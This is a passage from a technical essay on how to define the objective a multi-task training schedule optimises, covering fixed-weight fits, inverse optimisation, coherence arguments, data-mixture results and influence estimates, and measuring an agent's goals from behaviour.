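At the end point, the first equation gives w = 0.06 and the second gives w = 0.13, so no single weight satisfies both. Discounted exposure also differs by direction, with about 0.05 on task 1 in the x direction and 0.12 in the y direction. Total exposure is still (0.50, 0.50) and the final phase is still (0, 1), but those definitions always give an answer because they don't depend on the finished model.

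In a real network with two tasks and 120 million parameters, one unknown weight would have to satisfy 120 million equations.

This schedule ends with losses of 5.17 on task 1 and 0.268 on task 2. No fixed-weight run of length 2 ends with exactly the same losses, so no fixed weights describe the schedule exactly. However, a fixed weight of 0.118 on task 1 gives the same task 1 loss and a task 2 loss about 1% lower.

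An observer could accept weights that make the model nearly stationary, but the answer may depend on how "nearly" is defined. Chan and Lee (2017), in *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization*, give an example with two objectives and a constraint where only weights of zero satisfy the equations. To rule those out, one can fix one of the weights at 1 and minimize the remaining error. The best fit is then (1, 0) if the first weight is fixed, which ignores the second objective, and (0, 1) if the second is fixed.

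The two-parameter run is less sensitive to the choice of which quantity to fix. Task 1's share is 0.122 with the first weight fixed, 0.117 with the second weight fixed, and 0.118 with their sum fixed.

Chan and Lee propose choosing weights whose optimum preserves the original trade-off, for example by changing every loss by the same percentage. They developed the method for problems such as radiation therapy, where a treatment plan may reflect a doctor's priorities without being exactly optimal. In the two-parameter run, the method gives task 1 a weight of 0.123, and the optimum for that weight is 0.3% better on both tasks. The method assumes that the finished model's losses reflect what somebody wanted, which may be false for a run that ended only because the budget ran out.

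### Why some objective always fits

A sceptic could reply that an exact objective exists after all. The finished model minimises

$$\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta_T\|^2$$

its squared distance from itself. This works for every run, including one that trained on random labels, so it says nothing about what the schedule did.

A similar objection arises in the debate over whether rational agents must pursue goals. Some argue that a consistent agent must act as if it maximised a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome or history. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the AI researcher Rohin Shah's reply that maximising a utility function does not imply having goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the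 example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its behaviour is optimal under a utility function that equals 1 whenever the creature does what it actually does.

The claim that a run has a certain kind of objective is therefore informative only if the observer restricts the allowed objectives before looking at the result. Fixed weighted sums of the two task losses are one such restricted class, and the two-parameter run shows that a trained model may not minimize any of them. Allowing a wider class may not help. For example, the gradient of any smooth function that increases with both losses is still a combination of the two task gradients with positive weights, and no such combination is zero at (−0.97, −0.27).

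The observer should also set a tolerance in advance. The two-parameter run has a matching fixed-weight run if losses within 2% count as the same, but none if the models themselves have to be the same.

An observer can also test an objective on runs not used to find it. In the one-parameter example, training with fixed weights of (0.27, 0.73) ends where the schedule does from every starting point. Squared distance from −0.40 fails this test because the schedule ends at 0.01 when it starts at x = 3. The weight of 0.118 in the two-parameter example also fails. It closely matches the schedule from (0, 0), but from (3, 3) the schedule ends with losses of 5.03 and 0.29, while the fixed-weight run ends with 4.22 and 0.43.

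### Choosing a definition for a purpose

For prediction, the best definition depends on what the developer plans to change. The final-phase weights show where the model will go if training continues with the same mixture. In the one-parameter example, that is x = −1. To estimate the effect of adding a little data earlier in training, the developer needs discounted exposure or the influence formula. Both rely on the curvature along the original path, so they become less reliable for larger changes.

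An auditor who wants to know what a design favours should start with the developers' score. In RegMix-D, the score explains why the mixture included the other domains. From the mixture alone, an auditor might think the developers valued those domains for their own sake. If the schedule is adaptive and has a potential function, that function shows how the rule trades one loss against another.

Loss curves alone are weaker evidence. Rukhovich and colleagues show that an individual task's loss can rise and fall even when the task weights never change, so an auditor cannot infer from such a curve that the developers changed the mixture partway through.

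Reproducing a model requires the full schedule, including its order, learning rates and random numbers. If similar losses are enough, the relevant definition is the fixed-weight run whose losses match, because the losses are what have to agree. Defining the objective by total exposure to each task is riskier. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) compared an adaptive run with a model of the same size trained on that run's average weights.

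| Average loss per token over 22 domains | 280 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 2.32 | 1.87 |
| Adaptive run | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| Fixed mixture with the adaptive run's average weights | 2.13 | 1.83 |

Training with the average weights produced a better model than the adaptive run did, with a lower loss on its worst domain. But the adaptive run sampled the domains equally and changed their loss weights, while the fixed run used the average weights as sampling probabilities. Xie and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the gap, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging over time.

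Assigning responsibility for a result requires comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. The one-parameter model ended at −0.40, but it would have ended at −0.63 without training on task 1 and at +0.63 without training on task 2. The two tasks therefore moved the result by 0.23 and 1.03, a split of (0.18, 0.82) that matches none of the weights in the earlier table.

Even this split does not show the whole effect. Training on task 2 raised the final loss on task 1 by 0.91, while training on task 1 raised the final loss on task 2 by 0.11. The first figure is more useful than an overall share for identifying which data harmed task 1.

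Wang and colleagues mention copyright disputes and payments to data suppliers as uses for influence estimates. Older estimates that use only the finished model give two copies of a text the same score even if one appeared early in training and the other late. The newer formula can give them different scores, but it still assigns influence to the data and not to the person who scheduled it. In the one-parameter example, reversing the order of the same data moves the result by 0.80, and whoever chose the order is responsible for that difference.

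### What goals the trained model has

These definitions describe a model's training or its losses on the training tasks, so none of them shows what the finished model is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything. Suppose the exit in every training maze is beside a green door. An agent that looks for exits and one that looks for green doors can earn identical rewards in all of these mazes. They would then have the same losses under every schedule and every set of weights on the mazes.

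*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) assesses goals from behaviour. It measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's choices by assuming that the agent pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random. The comparison allows for any level of competence, so an agent can count as pursuing a goal even if it does so badly.

In their example, a mouse can move towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. If it always moves towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always moves away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function.

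When the goal is unknown, the method selects the best predictor from a stated class of utility functions, so the observer has to restrict the candidates here too. The result depends as much on which situations the observer chooses. In the original mazes, seeking exits and seeking green doors predict the same moves and get the same score. An observer would have to separate the exit from the door to find out which one the agent seeks.
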